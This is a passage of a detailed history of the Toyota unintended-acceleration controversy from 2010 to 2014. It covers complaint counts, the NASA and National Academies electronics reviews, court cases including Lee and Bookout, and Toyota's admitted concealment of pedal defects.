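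The next day, LaHood called the recalled cars "not safe" and Akio Toyoda, the company's president and grandson of its founder, apologized to the same committee, according to Reuters' *Toyota chairman Akio Toyoda apologizes to consumers*. LaHood also testified to a Senate committee on March 2 (*Toyota's Recalls and the Government's Response*, 2010), and a House subcommittee held a follow-up hearing on May 20. Lawmakers pressed NHTSA about its lack of electronics expertise, and in March the agency asked NASA to examine Toyota's throttle system.

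### Counting complaints and deaths

The recalls and hearings raised the number of complaints, because publicity prompts drivers to report old events and to suspect the car. NHTSA received more than 38,000 complaints of all kinds in 2009 and over 65,000 in 2010. Of the complaints about unintended acceleration in Toyotas that it had received by early 2010, 71 percent came after the October 2009 recall. In an ordinary year, drivers send about two thirds of their complaints within a month of the event, but during the scare a quarter of the complaints about unintended acceleration described events more than a year old.

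The death toll rose even faster.

| Counted up to | Alleged deaths | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009, before the recall | 15 | NHTSA |
| February 23, 2010 | 19 | Bart Stupak, subcommittee chairman |
| March 5, 2010 | 60 | NHTSA, in a later count |
| March 14, 2010 | 52 | Associated Press |
| December 31, 2010 | 93 | NHTSA |

The counts differ partly because NHTSA's later search deliberately included every death, even those of pedestrians and people in other cars. Some public statements also made complaints sound like findings. Stupak, citing the agency, said that sudden acceleration in Toyotas had "led to" 19 deaths, nearly twice the number for all other makers combined, as SooToday (2010) reported. An Associated Press story in The Washington Times (2010) said that regulators had "linked" 52 deaths to crashes allegedly caused by accelerator problems, though the agency had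 only received complaints about them.

When NHTSA reviewed the 75 fatal crashes behind the figure of 93 deaths, only 21 of the complaints specifically alleged unintended acceleration. In others, a relative had asked whether a car that ran off the road might have had the defect. Twenty-two of the cars had a cable throttle. Police blamed alcohol or drugs in 12 crashes, and their reports suggested a medical emergency in 11 and a pedal error in four.

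NHTSA traced four of the 93 deaths to the car, all of them in the Saylor crash. It also knew of a fifth, in the 2007 Camry crash, which nobody had reported as a complaint. Many of the crashes in the complaints had nothing to do with a defect. For most of the other 89 deaths, the agency found no substantial evidence either way, and it had recorder data for only five crashes. Investigators therefore did not show that Toyota's cars killed all 93 people, or that drivers were at fault in the other 89 deaths.

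Data recorders in the cars helped clarify what happened in the crashes that NHTSA inspected in 2010. NHTSA attributed 39 of those crashes to pedal misapplication, and in 24 of the 39 the driver was 65 or older.

By mid-March, more than 60 owners had said their cars accelerated again after the recall repair, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Runaway Toyota Prius*. Botched repairs could explain some of these reports, but others may have come from drivers who pressed the wrong pedal both times, which no repair would have prevented.

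### What David Gilbert's short circuit showed

On February 22, the night before the first hearing, ABC's "World News" showed correspondent Brian Ross driving a Toyota Avalon that sped up without his touching the accelerator. David Gilbert, who taught automotive technology at Southern Illinois University, had rigged the car. He had done the research for Safety Research & Strategies, a firm whose clients include lawyers. WardsAuto reported that Toyota complained ABC had not disclosed who paid for his work.

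Gilbert tested whether an electrical fault could open the throttle without the engine computer detecting it, even though the computer checks the pedal's two sensors against each other. He first joined the two signal wires through a 200-ohm resistor, which partly mixed the signals. The engine ran normally, and the computer stored no fault code. He then connected a 5-volt supply wire to the second sensor's signal wire. The resistor carried part of that voltage to the first signal wire, so both signals rose together. The computer treated this as a driver pressing the accelerator and opened the throttle. Gilbert then checked with a code reader and found no fault codes.

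Toyota's lawyers asked Exponent, an engineering consulting firm, to respond. Exponent's *Evaluation of the Gilbert Demonstration* (2010) reported that the firm had repeated the experiment on another Avalon with the same result. It argued that for the same fault to occur on the road, the insulation on three wires would have to fail in the right order and with the right resistance between them. Such damage would leave visible marks, and no inspector had found any. Exponent could also make engines race in cars from Mercedes, BMW, Honda, Subaru and Chrysler by making small changes to the wiring.

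Gilbert's finding mattered because Toyota treated the absence of a trouble code as evidence that the electronics had worked, and he had produced a serious fault that left no code. Less than a month before, Exponent had written in an earlier report for the lawyers that its tests had found no circumstances that might lead to unintended acceleration. Michael Pecht, an engineering professor whom the House committee consulted, criticized that report because Exponent had tested only six vehicles and had not studied the software.

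But Gilbert had not shown that the fault ever happened outside his experiment. NASA and NHTSA later agreed that it was possible in theory but found no sign of it on the road. If many carmakers' systems had the same weakness, as Exponent's tests on other makes suggested, it could hardly explain why Toyota attracted so many complaints, though this would not prove that the design was safe enough.

ABC's editing weakened the story. As the Avalon sped up, viewers saw a shot of the tachometer, which measures engine speed, jumping from under 1,000 to over 6,000 revolutions per minute in less than a second. An engine cannot speed up that fast while moving a car, and the camera crew had filmed the shot with the car parked. The speedometer read zero, and dashboard lights showed an open door, an unfastened seat belt and the parking brake on.

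ABC replaced the shot and called it "a misjudgment made in the editing room", according to *2-second video causes headache for ABC News* (2010), an Associated Press story on 6abc. The network said the camera had shaken too much during the drive and the needle had shown the same thing every time. Toyota disputed this. More than 100 Toyota dealers in the Southeast had already agreed to pull their advertising from ABC stations over Ross's earlier reports.

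The false shot exaggerated how violently the car responded, but the acceleration was real, and Exponent reproduced it. Gilbert also told viewers on camera that he had created the fault himself, whereas CBS did not tell its viewers in 1986 that someone had supplied the pressure that moved the Audi's pedal.

### James Sikes's runaway Prius

Toyota invited reporters to its California headquarters on March 8 to hear experts rebut Gilbert. Hours later James Sikes, 61, called 911 from an interstate east of San Diego and said the accelerator of his 2008 Prius had stuck. The car reached 94 mph. In two calls over 23 minutes, the dispatcher repeatedly told him to shift to neutral and turn the car off. Sikes later said he had put the phone down to keep both hands on the wheel and had feared the car would flip if he shifted to neutral at that speed. A highway patrol officer drew alongside and told him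 over a loudspeaker to push the brake to the floor and apply the emergency brake. Sikes turned the car off at about 50 mph.

Engineers from Toyota and NHTSA examined the Prius on March 10 and 11 while a congressional staff member watched. They drove it for two hours and could not reproduce the event. The accelerator moved freely, and the power button and gear lever worked. Sikes's car was on the recall list for floor mats but not for sticking pedals. The mat was the right one, and although it was unhooked, it wasn't touching the accelerator. The front brake pads had worn away completely.

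The Prius also had a safeguard that cut engine power if the driver pressed the brake moderately while the accelerator was more than about halfway down. It worked in every test. Toyota (2010) announced that the car's computer had recorded both pedals being pressed and released many times in quick succession. If the accelerator had stuck to the floor, as Sikes described, the computer should have recorded it as held down throughout, and one firm press of the brake should have cut the power.

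The inspection therefore made Sikes's account very unlikely. The worn pads are not enough to support it, because light or repeated braking could have destroyed them without triggering the safeguard. The evidence also does not fit the usual pedal mistake, which lasts seconds. A spokesman for a Republican congressman questioned Sikes's credibility, but the engineers had no evidence of what Sikes intended. His lawyer said Sikes did not plan to sue. His wife said that he stood by his story and that they were getting death threats.

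Some of the evidence came from Toyota, which had an interest in the result, though NHTSA's engineers had also failed to make the car run away. "We may never know exactly what happened with this car," the agency said, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota Casts Doubt on Runaway Prius Claim* (2010). NHTSA bought the accelerator pedal, the throttle and the car's two computers from Sikes for $2,500 to study them further.

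## The NASA and National Academies reviews of Toyota's electronics, 2010–2012

The recalls for trapped and sticking pedals did not settle whether Toyota's electronic throttle was also at fault. In March 2010 NHTSA asked the NASA Engineering and Safety Center to investigate that question, because its engineers had long experience with spacecraft, aircraft and accident investigations. The Transportation Department also commissioned the National Academies to review unintended acceleration across the industry.

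### What NASA's engineers did in ten months

According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), the engineers had to determine whether the throttle system had weaknesses that could make a car accelerate by itself, and whether they could realistically cause trouble in owners' cars. The engineers concentrated on the four-cylinder 2005 Camry because its parts resembled those of both older and newer models. NHTSA gave them six Camrys bought from owners who had complained.

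The engineers never found a Toyota that would repeatedly surge at high power on its own, so they had no failure to examine. Instead, they assumed a flaw existed and worked out what it would have to do. To match the worst complaints, it would have to open the throttle more than 25 degrees beyond idle without leaving a trouble code.

From mid-April to mid-August 2010, a software team at two sites in California studied the engine computer's program, which had more than 280,000 lines of code. The team used an interpreter and rough machine translation for the Japanese. Three tools, Coverity, CodeSonar and Uno, searched for common programming mistakes, such as using a value before it has been set. Another tool, Spin, looked for timing errors by working through the possible orders of events. An engine computer switches rapidly between tasks, and a mistake may do harm only when two tasks use the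 same data at the wrong moment. The team also modeled the throttle control mathematically and checked the results against real Camrys. In 258,048 runs of the model, the part of the program that controls idle speed never commanded more than 11.6 degrees of throttle.

NASA's team found no software defect that could open the throttle by itself, but qualified the finding with the words "With the tools utilized during the course of this study". This qualification matters because the code was hard to analyze. The National Academies committee, which read the technical appendix, noted that all the tasks shared one block of memory and could write anywhere in it, whereas in other designs each task has private memory. The shared memory ruled out some automated checks, so the analysts had to inspect the code by hand. It also meant that an error in a minor task could in principle overwrite data that the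 throttle depended on. Toyota protected some of its data by storing a second, inverted copy and comparing the two, and NASA's team could not demonstrate any corruption inside the program.

The team could not test one possible failure. The second of the computer's two processors did not calculate the throttle command independently, so it might not detect the fault if the main processor wrongly opened the throttle but otherwise ran normally. NASA treated this failure as theoretical because its engineers found nothing in the code that would start it. They also left some questions out of the study, including how much margin for error the timing of the computer's signals had and whether Toyota had managed hazards properly when designing the system.

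Electromagnetic interference was another possible cause, because it can disturb a circuit briefly and leave no trace. The team ran the six complaint cars on rollers and exposed them to radio fields of 100 to 250 volts per meter, compared with about 30 in typical certification tests. Some engines slowed or stalled, but no throttle opened. The engineers raised the engine speed once, by separating the two pedal-signal wires from their bundle and feeding a strong signal directly into both, which would not happen in normal driving.

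### Whiskers in a pedal

NASA's engineers examined an old pedal assembly kept by an owner who had complained about a faulty accelerator in a 2002 Toyota. The pedal's two position sensors should have been electrically separate, but the engineers measured a connection of about 248 ohms between their outputs. When they took the pedal apart, they found that a tin whisker, a hair-like crystal that can grow out of tin plating over time, had grown from one sensor's terminal to the other's. It was 1.9 millimeters long and less than two thousandths of a millimeter thick.

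A second whisker of similar length was growing from a 5-volt supply terminal next to one of the sensor outputs, but it hadn't touched anything. If it had touched that output, the pedal would have had the same two wrong connections that David Gilbert had made by hand for ABC. The engineers found whiskers in similar places in pedals of the same type that had not failed.

They then reproduced the single short circuit in a 2005 Camry. When the short formed while the car was running, the computer stored a trouble code and limited the throttle, as designed. After the next restart, though, the safeguard worked only if the driver pressed the pedal quickly. If the driver pressed it slowly, the car responded in jumps and could reach full throttle. After the third restart, the warning light went out. If the short formed while the car was parked and the driver started the engine with the accelerator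 partly pressed, the computer stored no code.

This was a real electronic defect, and the system did not respond to it as Toyota had described. The defect did not make the car run away, because the throttle always closed when the driver released the pedal, and the brakes worked. NHTSA judged that it posed no significant safety risk. That is reasonable for the whisker alone, but a car with one undetected short has lost part of its protection against a second.

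### The double fault

NASA's engineers confirmed that two faults together could open the throttle fully without setting a trouble code. The engine computer accepts the pedal sensors' two voltages only if they keep a fixed relationship. About 86 percent of all possible pairs of voltages are invalid and set a code, and about 7 percent look like a genuine request for a large throttle opening. The faults would need resistances that produced a pair in that 7 percent.

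The two faults would also have to affect the right wires. The pedal circuit has six wires, which allows 21 simple faults (six breaks and 15 short circuits between two wires), and only two of the 21 would work for most of the dangerous combinations. Either both faults had to occur within half a second, or the resistance of the earlier one had to stay in a narrow range, roughly 130 to 200 ohms in one make of pedal, until the other occurred. For some combinations, the driver also had to let the pedal return to idle within half a second.

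The pedals' design made a whisker less likely to meet these conditions. A first fault could stay hidden only in the newer pedals, which Toyota fitted to Camrys from the 2007 model year. One version of these had its circuit embedded in solid plastic, and the other kept the two sensor outputs far apart. In the older pedals, where whiskers did grow, the first short normally set a diagnostic code. But moisture, salt and other contaminants can also create stray connections, so the faults could arise without whiskers.

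NASA's engineers found no such connections in the six complaint cars. NHTSA examined data from 188 other Toyotas whose owners had complained and found no proof that second faults were occurring.

### Did the repair records rule it out?

The agencies relied heavily on warranty records to judge whether double faults were happening on the road. If they were, the records should have contained many trouble codes from near misses.

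At least three reviewers read each of the 831 complaints about unintended acceleration in Camrys with electronic throttles. They classified 540 as large surges of unknown cause, and 305 of those happened within the first 36,000 miles, the usual warranty period. Over the same mileage, dealers made only 249 repairs involving pedal trouble codes. NASA concluded that the repairs did not support an electronic cause.

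Quality Control Systems Corp. criticized this comparison in *Consumer Complaints and Warranty Repairs in NASA-NHTSA’s Toyota Study of Unintended Acceleration* (2011), which it wrote for Safety Research & Strategies, the company for which Gilbert had done his research. The firm pointed out that nobody knows what share of drivers report a surge to the government, or what share of electrical faults end in a warranty repair. If 57 fewer owners had complained, the repairs would have outnumbered the complaints, and the same reasoning would have favored an electronic cause without any change in the cars.

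The firm also found errors in the data. Reviewers had counted some complaints as surges with weak brakes even though the drivers said that braking had stopped the car. Some faults did not lead to repairs. Toyota had received 29 warranty claims about 2004 and 2005 Priuses that lost accelerator response, but had no repair to offer. Drivers might well have ignored a general-purpose "check engine" light that came on and went out again.

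These objections are right that comparing the two totals proves nothing, but NASA's own figures allow a better test. If voltages fall at random, about 86 percent of fault pairs should set a code and 7 percent should pass as a press of the pedal, a ratio of about 12 to 1. If double faults had caused all 305 complaints, there should have been roughly 3,700 codes in the same mileage. Dealers made 249 repairs, so about 14 of every 15 codes would have had to go unrepaired. Conversely, 249 repairs would correspond to about 20 undetected surges, and the conditions on wiring and timing would make that number much smaller.

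This calculation is rough because nobody measured how such faults were distributed across the possible voltages. But the gap is wide enough that double faults are very unlikely to explain most of the complaints, though they could explain a few.

The mileage of the cars is further evidence that failing pedal circuits did not cause the surges. Complaints of large surges were most common in the first 10,000 miles and then declined, as with the cars in the 1989 study. In the older Camrys, pedal trouble codes became more common with mileage, at least until the warranty ran out. If failing circuits had caused the surges, complaints should have risen along with the codes.

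None of this applies to the software, because a program error could open the throttle without producing any near misses. The evidence against such an error therefore came mainly from the four months the team spent examining the code.

### "The verdict is in"

Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood announced the results on February 8, 2011. In the press release, which the U.S. Department of Transportation (2019) later reposted, he said that "the verdict is in" and that "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas." He told the Washington Post the same thing and added "Period," according to the magazine IEEE Spectrum, which quoted his words alongside NASA's.

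NASA had been far more cautious. Its engineers wrote that their tests did not find the electronics to be a likely cause of the large surges that owners described. They added that a failure to find proof did not mean the electronics could not cause a surge, and that it "does not vindicate the system". They thought modern cars were too complex for any reasonable amount of testing to prove the electronics free of errors. Michael Kirsch, who helped lead the team, told the Post that they could call an electronic cause unlikely but not impossible.

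LaHood's statement suited Toyota better because it left nothing to investigate, while NASA's left open the possibility of a rare fault that nobody had yet found. Toyota's shares rose about 5 percent, and the company said it hoped the study would end "unsupported speculation" about its throttle. A lawyer for owners suing Toyota replied that repaired cars were still accelerating out of control.

Suppose that an electronic fault caused a share *f* of the reported surges, and that inspectors would recognize it if they saw it. The chance that *n* randomly chosen complaint cars all lack the fault is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. For the six complaint cars, that chance falls below 5 percent only when *f* is about 39 percent or more. Finding no fault in six cars therefore makes it unlikely that such a fault caused half of the surges, but all six could easily have lacked a fault that caused a tenth.

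Driving more test miles would not have helped much. Toyota reported 35 million miles of system testing between 2005 and 2010, while drivers of all makes reported about one unintended acceleration for every 1.4 billion miles. If that rate applied in testing, Toyota had about a 1 in 40 chance of seeing a single event. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fault is rarer than that, a company would have to drive about 4.2 billion miles without an event. For faults this rare, engineers have to study the design and the crashes.

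### What the crash recorders added

In field inspections between March and early August 2010, NHTSA examined 58 Toyotas involved in crashes blamed on unintended acceleration. It learned of about half the crashes from complaints it received, and of the rest from police, insurers, the news media and Toyota.

| What NHTSA concluded | Cars |
|---|---|
| No usable recorder data | 6 |
| Not unintended acceleration after all | 12 |
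| Floor mat trapped the accelerator | 1 |
| Wrong pedal: no braking recorded | 29 |
| Wrong pedal: brake on only in the last second or so | 6 |
| Wrong pedal: both pedals apparently pressed | 1 |
| Wrong pedal: braking not described in the summary | 3 |

The 12 cars in the second row include five that left the road for unexplained reasons, with little or no acceleration or braking. Of the 39 crashes that NHTSA attributed to drivers pressing the wrong pedal, 28 began at 15 mph or less, and 27 of those happened in a confined space such as a driveway or parking lot. Most of the others began as the driver slowed for an intersection.

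The lack of braking is the strongest evidence against an electronic cause because it does not depend on any theory of how the throttle might fail. Finding no electronic fault in 40 surges makes it unlikely, by the same arithmetic as before, that such faults caused more than about 7 percent of crashes like these.

That estimate assumes a random sample, but NHTSA chose cars whose recorders it could read. The 2005 Camry, whose software NASA had studied, could not have contributed any pedal readings because its recorder stored nothing from before a crash. The recorder data show that electronic faults were not the usual cause, but they cannot rule out such faults, and even 7 percent would be a large number of crashes.

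### The National Academies' judgment

The National Academies committee concluded in its 2012 review that NHTSA had been justified in closing its investigation of Toyota's electronics. It found that the agency's own inquiries, the complaints, the crash recorder data and NASA's study all supported that decision. It also accepted the agency's long-standing rule for attributing low-speed surges to pedal misapplication.

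The committee added that even after such a finding, investigators should ask what in the car had contributed to the mistake. NHTSA's testers, for example, had noticed that the electronic accelerator in the 2002 Camry felt different from the older cable pedal. Its resistance was somewhat like the brake's, and they speculated that drivers might find the two harder to tell apart. Measurements of the pedals' position gave no reason to think that Camry drivers were more prone to the mistake than others. But if the testers were right about the feel, the switch to an electronic throttle could have increased surges without any fault in the electronics.

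The committee found NHTSA's work good enough for deciding about recalls, but did not ask whether the agency could discover every way in which electronics might fail. NHTSA's record on this was weaker, because it had needed NASA's expertise in software analysis, electronics and electromagnetic interference. In 2011 the department's inspector general did not dispute the agency's conclusions about unintended acceleration, but recommended that it set up a regular process for getting outside help. NHTSA said it would hire more specialists as its needs and funding allowed. An agency that has to borrow experts to examine a car's software will find it hard to convince a worried public that the software is safe, even when its conclusions are right.

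### How independent was the study?

In May 2011, Safety Research & Strategies published *An Examination of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (Kane, Liberman and colleagues, 2011), which argued that the study was neither broad nor independent. NHTSA had paid for it, and the officials who directed it had overseen the earlier Toyota investigations. The team had no specialist in car engine management and relied on Toyota's engineers to explain the system. Exponent, which Toyota's lawyers had hired, had analyzed the warranty claims, and NHTSA had used that analysis without naming the firm.

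The complaint about Exponent is the most serious. The warranty data were central to the case against tin whiskers, and readers needed to know that a firm working for the defense had analyzed them. Outsiders could not check the work because NHTSA blacked out parts of the reports and kept the warranty data secret, even though Toyota's lawyer had agreed to the release of a random sample of up to 1 percent, according to Quality Control Systems Corp. When Quality Control Systems requested the data behind the study, NASA replied that the data were not its records.

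The team's dependence on Toyota's engineers did less harm because NASA's staff read the source code themselves and tested what the engineers told them on real cars. That is how they learned that the shorted pedal did not behave as Toyota had said.

Kane and colleagues also wanted more research on whiskers, since the team had found them in virtually every older pedal it inspected. The request was sensible because the team had opened only a handful of pedals. But if whiskers were both common and dangerous, repair shops should have seen far more pedal faults than they did. The critics' claim that NASA had linked a whisker to an unintended acceleration also needs qualification, because the pedal in question responded jerkily but never held the throttle open after the driver released it.

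The two sides' claims about complaints were partly about different cars. NASA had found no consistent rise in complaints across Toyota's models when each received an electronic throttle. Kane and colleagues said that the complaint rate for Camrys had risen before any news coverage, as NHTSA's 2004 chart also suggested. Both claims can be true, and a change in pedal feel could explain a rise in one model as well as a fault could.

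The critics' best general point was that a fault very unlikely in any one car may still affect many people when a company sells millions. NASA's findings are compatible with such a fault, though LaHood ruled one out with his "Period." The critics had not demonstrated a fault either, and they had not read the source code. Experts for drivers who sued Toyota later read it and testified that it had serious flaws.

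## Toyota in court and in the market, 2010–2014, and the rules that followed

NASA and the National Academies had assessed how likely an electronic fault was across millions of cars. Courts had to rule on particular crashes and on what Toyota had told the public, and some of the outcomes are hard to reconcile with the engineers' findings.

### Koua Fong Lee

On June 10, 2006, Koua Fong Lee was driving his pregnant wife, daughter, father and brother toward St. Paul, Minnesota, in a 1996 Camry. He left the interstate on a ramp that climbs to an intersection. He testified that he pressed the accelerator on the way up and braked at the top, about 600 feet from the intersection, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Adams v. Toyota Motor Corporation*. He and his passengers said he pumped the brakes and yelled that they weren't working. The Camry hit a car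 waiting at a red light at about 75 mph, killing its driver, Javis Trice-Adams, and his six-year-old son. Trice-Adams's niece Devyn Bolton, also six, died of her injuries about a year later.

A jury convicted Lee of vehicular homicide, and a judge sentenced him to eight years. After Toyota recalled newer Camrys in 2010, he asked a court to reconsider, citing other drivers' reports of surges in 1995 and 1996 models. The court threw out the conviction after he had spent more than two years in prison, and prosecutors did not try him again.

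The recalls helped free Lee, although they did not cover his car, which had a cable throttle and a different pedal. That does not make his release a mistake. The state had to prove his guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and reports from other owners, which the jury had not heard, raised a doubt.

The victims' relatives sued Toyota, and Lee eventually joined them as a plaintiff. Their expert, John Stilson, a mechanical engineer who had worked for Chrysler and Ford, argued that heat had jammed the throttle. Two plastic pulleys that operate the throttle sat under a plastic dust cover, about seven inches from an exhaust part that reaches 900°F or more. When Stilson heated the assembly to 160–165°F, the pulleys bound together. He had first moved the cruise-control arm out of its factory position, and in the one test he ran with the arm in place, the throttle did not stick. Toyota's expert, Steven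 MacLean, agreed that the pulleys would stick at 165°F, but when he drove a 1995 Camry on a route like Lee's, they never got that hot.

Three other owners of 1996 Camrys with more than 100,000 miles on them also described surges. One, Patrick Powers, said his car reached at least 95 mph on a freeway and barely slowed when he put both feet on the brake. Powers and another of the three acknowledged that the trouble stopped after a mechanic cleaned the throttle body. Their testimony therefore gives stronger support to Lee's claim that throttles in old Camrys could stick than to Stilson's theory of why. Toyota itself suggested a dirty throttle and pedal misapplication as possible causes of the crash.

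In 2015 the jury assigned 60 percent of the fault to Toyota and 40 percent to Lee, and awarded $14 million. Because of an earlier settlement, the judge reduced the award to the $11 million reported in MPR News' *Appeals court upholds $11 million jury award in Toyota crash* (2017). The appeals court upheld the finding of fault, but it asked only whether reasonable jurors could have reached it. Jurors don't explain their percentages, so nobody knows what they thought Lee had done wrong. A stuck throttle could explain the crash, because a driver who pumps the brakes at high engine power soon loses the brake booster's assistance. A foot on the accelerator could also explain it, and there was no recording of the pedals to show which happened.

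### Bookout v. Toyota and the death of a task

The crash that led to a trial over Toyota's software happened in Oklahoma in September 2007. Jean Bookout, 76, left a freeway in a 2005 Camry, sped down the off-ramp and crashed. She was badly hurt and her passenger died, according to Middleboro Review's *Embedded Expert* (2013), a blog's copy of a news report. Toyota blamed her. NASA had studied the software in that model more closely than in any other.

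The plaintiffs called Michael Barr, a consultant on embedded software, the kind built into machines. He and three colleagues had studied Toyota's source code for about 18 months in a secure room in Maryland. In October 2013 he showed the jury a set of slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that explained how he thought the throttle could stay open without the driver's foot on the pedal.

The engine computer's main processor ran 24 small programs, called tasks, in rapid alternation. Its operating system kept a list with one bit for each task. If something changed a task's bit, the system stopped running that task while the others continued, which Barr called "task death". The most important task appears in the slides only as Task X, with its real name hidden. About every eight thousandths of a second, it calculated how far the throttle should open and stored the result, which another task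 read to move the throttle. If Task X died, the last result stayed in memory, so the throttle stayed where it was and the accelerator had no effect.

Toyota had built in four layers of protection, and Barr found a gap in each.

| Safeguard | What it was for | Barr's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Second copies of important data | Reveal a value that has changed by accident | Toyota kept no second copy of the throttle number or the list of live tasks |
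| Limp-home modes and trouble codes | Limit the throttle and record the fault | All five of these modes, and most of the codes, depended on Task X |
| Watchdog timer | Restart the computer if its program stops checking in | It could not detect the death of most tasks |
| Monitor chip | Check the main processor from outside | After Task X died, it acted only when the driver pressed or released the brake |

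A bit can change because of an electrical disturbance or because a program writes to the wrong place in memory. Barr concentrated on the stack, a block of 4,096 bytes that holds the working data of whatever is running. If it overflows, it can overwrite the operating system's data next to it. Toyota had told NASA that the program used at most 41 percent of the stack. Barr calculated 94 percent, before counting functions that call themselves, whose stack use is hard to predict. He also said that NASA's engineers had wrongly believed both that the main processor's memory corrected its own errors and that Toyota had copied every critical value.

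These are the most important parts of his testimony, because they concern facts about the design that an engineer with the code could check. If he was right, NASA had reached its conclusion with mistaken information about how well the system was protected. Some of his other criticisms are weaker evidence about the crash. He counted more than 80,000 violations of MISRA-C, an industry guideline for writing safe code, and found 67 functions so complicated that he rated them untestable. Such code is likely to contain more bugs, but the counts don't show whether a bug opened the throttle in the Oklahoma crash.

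Engineers working for the plaintiffs also deliberately killed Task X in running Camrys. In one test, they did this while the cruise control was bringing the car back up to 68 mph. The car kept accelerating for about 30 seconds and passed 90 mph. No safeguard stepped in until the driver touched the brake. In another test, at about 45 mph, the driver was already pressing both pedals when the task died. The monitor chip did nothing for more than 30 seconds, until the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car.

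Neither test matches what Barr believed had happened to Bookout, who he said was not using cruise control and had not confused the pedals. If she was already braking when Task X died, the task would already have set the throttle to idle, because it responds within eight thousandths of a second of the driver lifting her foot from the accelerator, and nobody can move a foot to the brake that fast. The throttle would have stayed at idle and the brakes would have stopped the car. If her foot was still on the accelerator when the task died, her first press of the brake should have alerted the monitor chip, which closes the throttle in about a fifth of a second.

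For the car to run away, something else had to go wrong. Either the monitor chip, which Barr said was not completely reliable, also failed, or a second memory error wrote a large number where the throttle setting was stored. Barr compared memory errors to ricocheting bullets because one can cause others, but he did not identify a bug that would cause both errors in this car. He told the jury that he could not name the specific defect with certainty, because restarting a Toyota erased the evidence.

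The physical evidence from the road was better for the plaintiffs. In slides about the case, Koopman (2014), the plaintiffs' other software expert, cites 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that the driver was braking against an open throttle. An eyewitness described her as alert and using the brakes, photographs showed no trapped mat, and inspectors found no mechanical fault. The skid marks are hard to explain if she never touched the brake, but she may have braked late after pressing the wrong pedal. A car at 45 mph covers 150 feet in little more than two seconds, and in six of the 39 pedal errors that NHTSA identified from recorders, the driver braked only in the last second or so. The 2005 Camry's recorder stored nothing from before a crash, so it could not show when she braked.

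Based on NHTSA's recorder data, electronic faults seem to have caused at most about 7 percent of the crashes it inspected. If that rate applied to Bookout's crash, the evidence would have to be at least 13 times as likely under a software failure as under a pedal error for software to be the more probable explanation. The rate is only a rough guide, since most of the inspected crashes were in parking lots and driveways. Jurors may have found the skid marks and the witness persuasive enough to overcome those odds. Because so many things had to fail together in Barr's account, the software explanation for this crash is possible but doubtful.

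The jury found Toyota liable, and the two sides settled before it could decide on punitive damages. According to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), the firm that had criticized the NASA study, a dozen jurors stayed to discuss the trial with the judge and the plaintiffs' lawyers, and one of the lawyers came away sure that the jurors had been ready to punish Toyota.

Barr then announced, in a statement reproduced in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), that his team had found what NASA had looked for and missed. His discovery that the computer could lose control of the throttle without storing a fault code was important, but he had not shown that this had ever happened on the road. A federal judge made a similar distinction in another Toyota case, according to Midpage's legal database entry for *In re Toyota Motor Corp*. The judge excluded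 testimony about a specific "full-throttle bug" because the experts could have tested it and had not, but let a jury consider whether the design was defective.

### What Toyota admitted

The criminal case against Toyota was about dishonesty over two mechanical defects, trapped pedals and sticking pedals. On March 19, 2014, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged the company with one count of wire fraud, and it agreed to pay $1.2 billion. Toyota also accepted as true the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*, which describes how employees hid what they knew about the defects.

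In 2007, while Toyota was telling NHTSA that no cars needed a recall, its engineers found that some models were more prone to trap the accelerator, partly because a fully pressed pedal was too close to the floor. The company kept this from the agency and negotiated a recall of 55,000 mats. According to an internal e-mail, recalling the pedals could have cost more than $100 million. Engineers then set a minimum clearance of 10 millimeters, but Toyota applied it only to models due for a full redesign, which came every three to five years. The ES 350 in which the Saylor family died did not meet the new standard, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*.

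After that crash Toyota recalled eight models and assured customers that it had dealt with the "root cause". Its own measurements showed that the Corolla, which was not one of the eight, had no clearance. Toyota added the Corolla and two other models in January 2010, after NHTSA told it about more complaints.

Toyota went further to hide the sticking pedal. European customers had reported the fault in 2008, and Toyota began changing the part in new European cars in spring 2009. By mid-September its staff had reproduced the fault in a pedal from an American car. On October 5 engineers ordered an urgent change for the United States. On October 21 the engineers and the leaders of the recall decision group canceled the order, and told staff to pass on the cancellation by word of mouth so that NHTSA would not find out. When Toyota reissued the order in December, it labeled the change "minor",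 which let factories use up the old pedals. It also forbade its American sales company to send dealers repair instructions, because NHTSA would have received a copy.

Toyota told NHTSA about the design changes on January 16, 2010. It then told the agency and Congress, in a timeline, that it had first heard of the American problem in October 2009, although it had known since August. After one presentation to NHTSA, an employee who compared the presentation with the original European reports reportedly exclaimed, "Idiots! Someone will go to jail if lies are repeatedly told." Nobody went to jail, and Corporate Crime Reporter's *Toyota Gets Prosecution Deferred, No Corporate Crime Plea, No Individuals Charges* noted that the company did not have to plead guilty.

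Toyota had gone to the most trouble to hide the sticking pedals, the less dangerous of the two defects. George Venizelos, an FBI official, said at the announcement that Toyota had kept building cars with parts it "knew were deadly". That was a fair description of pedals that floor mats could trap, but NHTSA had not definitely linked any death to a sticking pedal.

The admissions also contain some evidence against an electronic cause. In September 2009 a manager gave Toyota executives a list of the confirmed types of unintended acceleration in North America: floor mats, the pedal material, and drivers pressing both pedals. Toyota's staff had less reason to slant an internal list than a public statement. But they could list only causes they had confirmed, so they would have missed a software fault that erased its own evidence.

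Under the agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, *Toyota Motor Corporation*, 2014), prosecutors would drop the charge after three years if Toyota kept its promises. The company could defend itself against private lawsuits as long as it did not contradict the facts it had admitted, so it could still deny that its software was at fault. An independent monitor would review the accuracy of its public safety statements and how it shared accident reports, but not whether its recall decisions were correct. Toyota said it had also improved its quality control and added four weeks to its development time for new cars.

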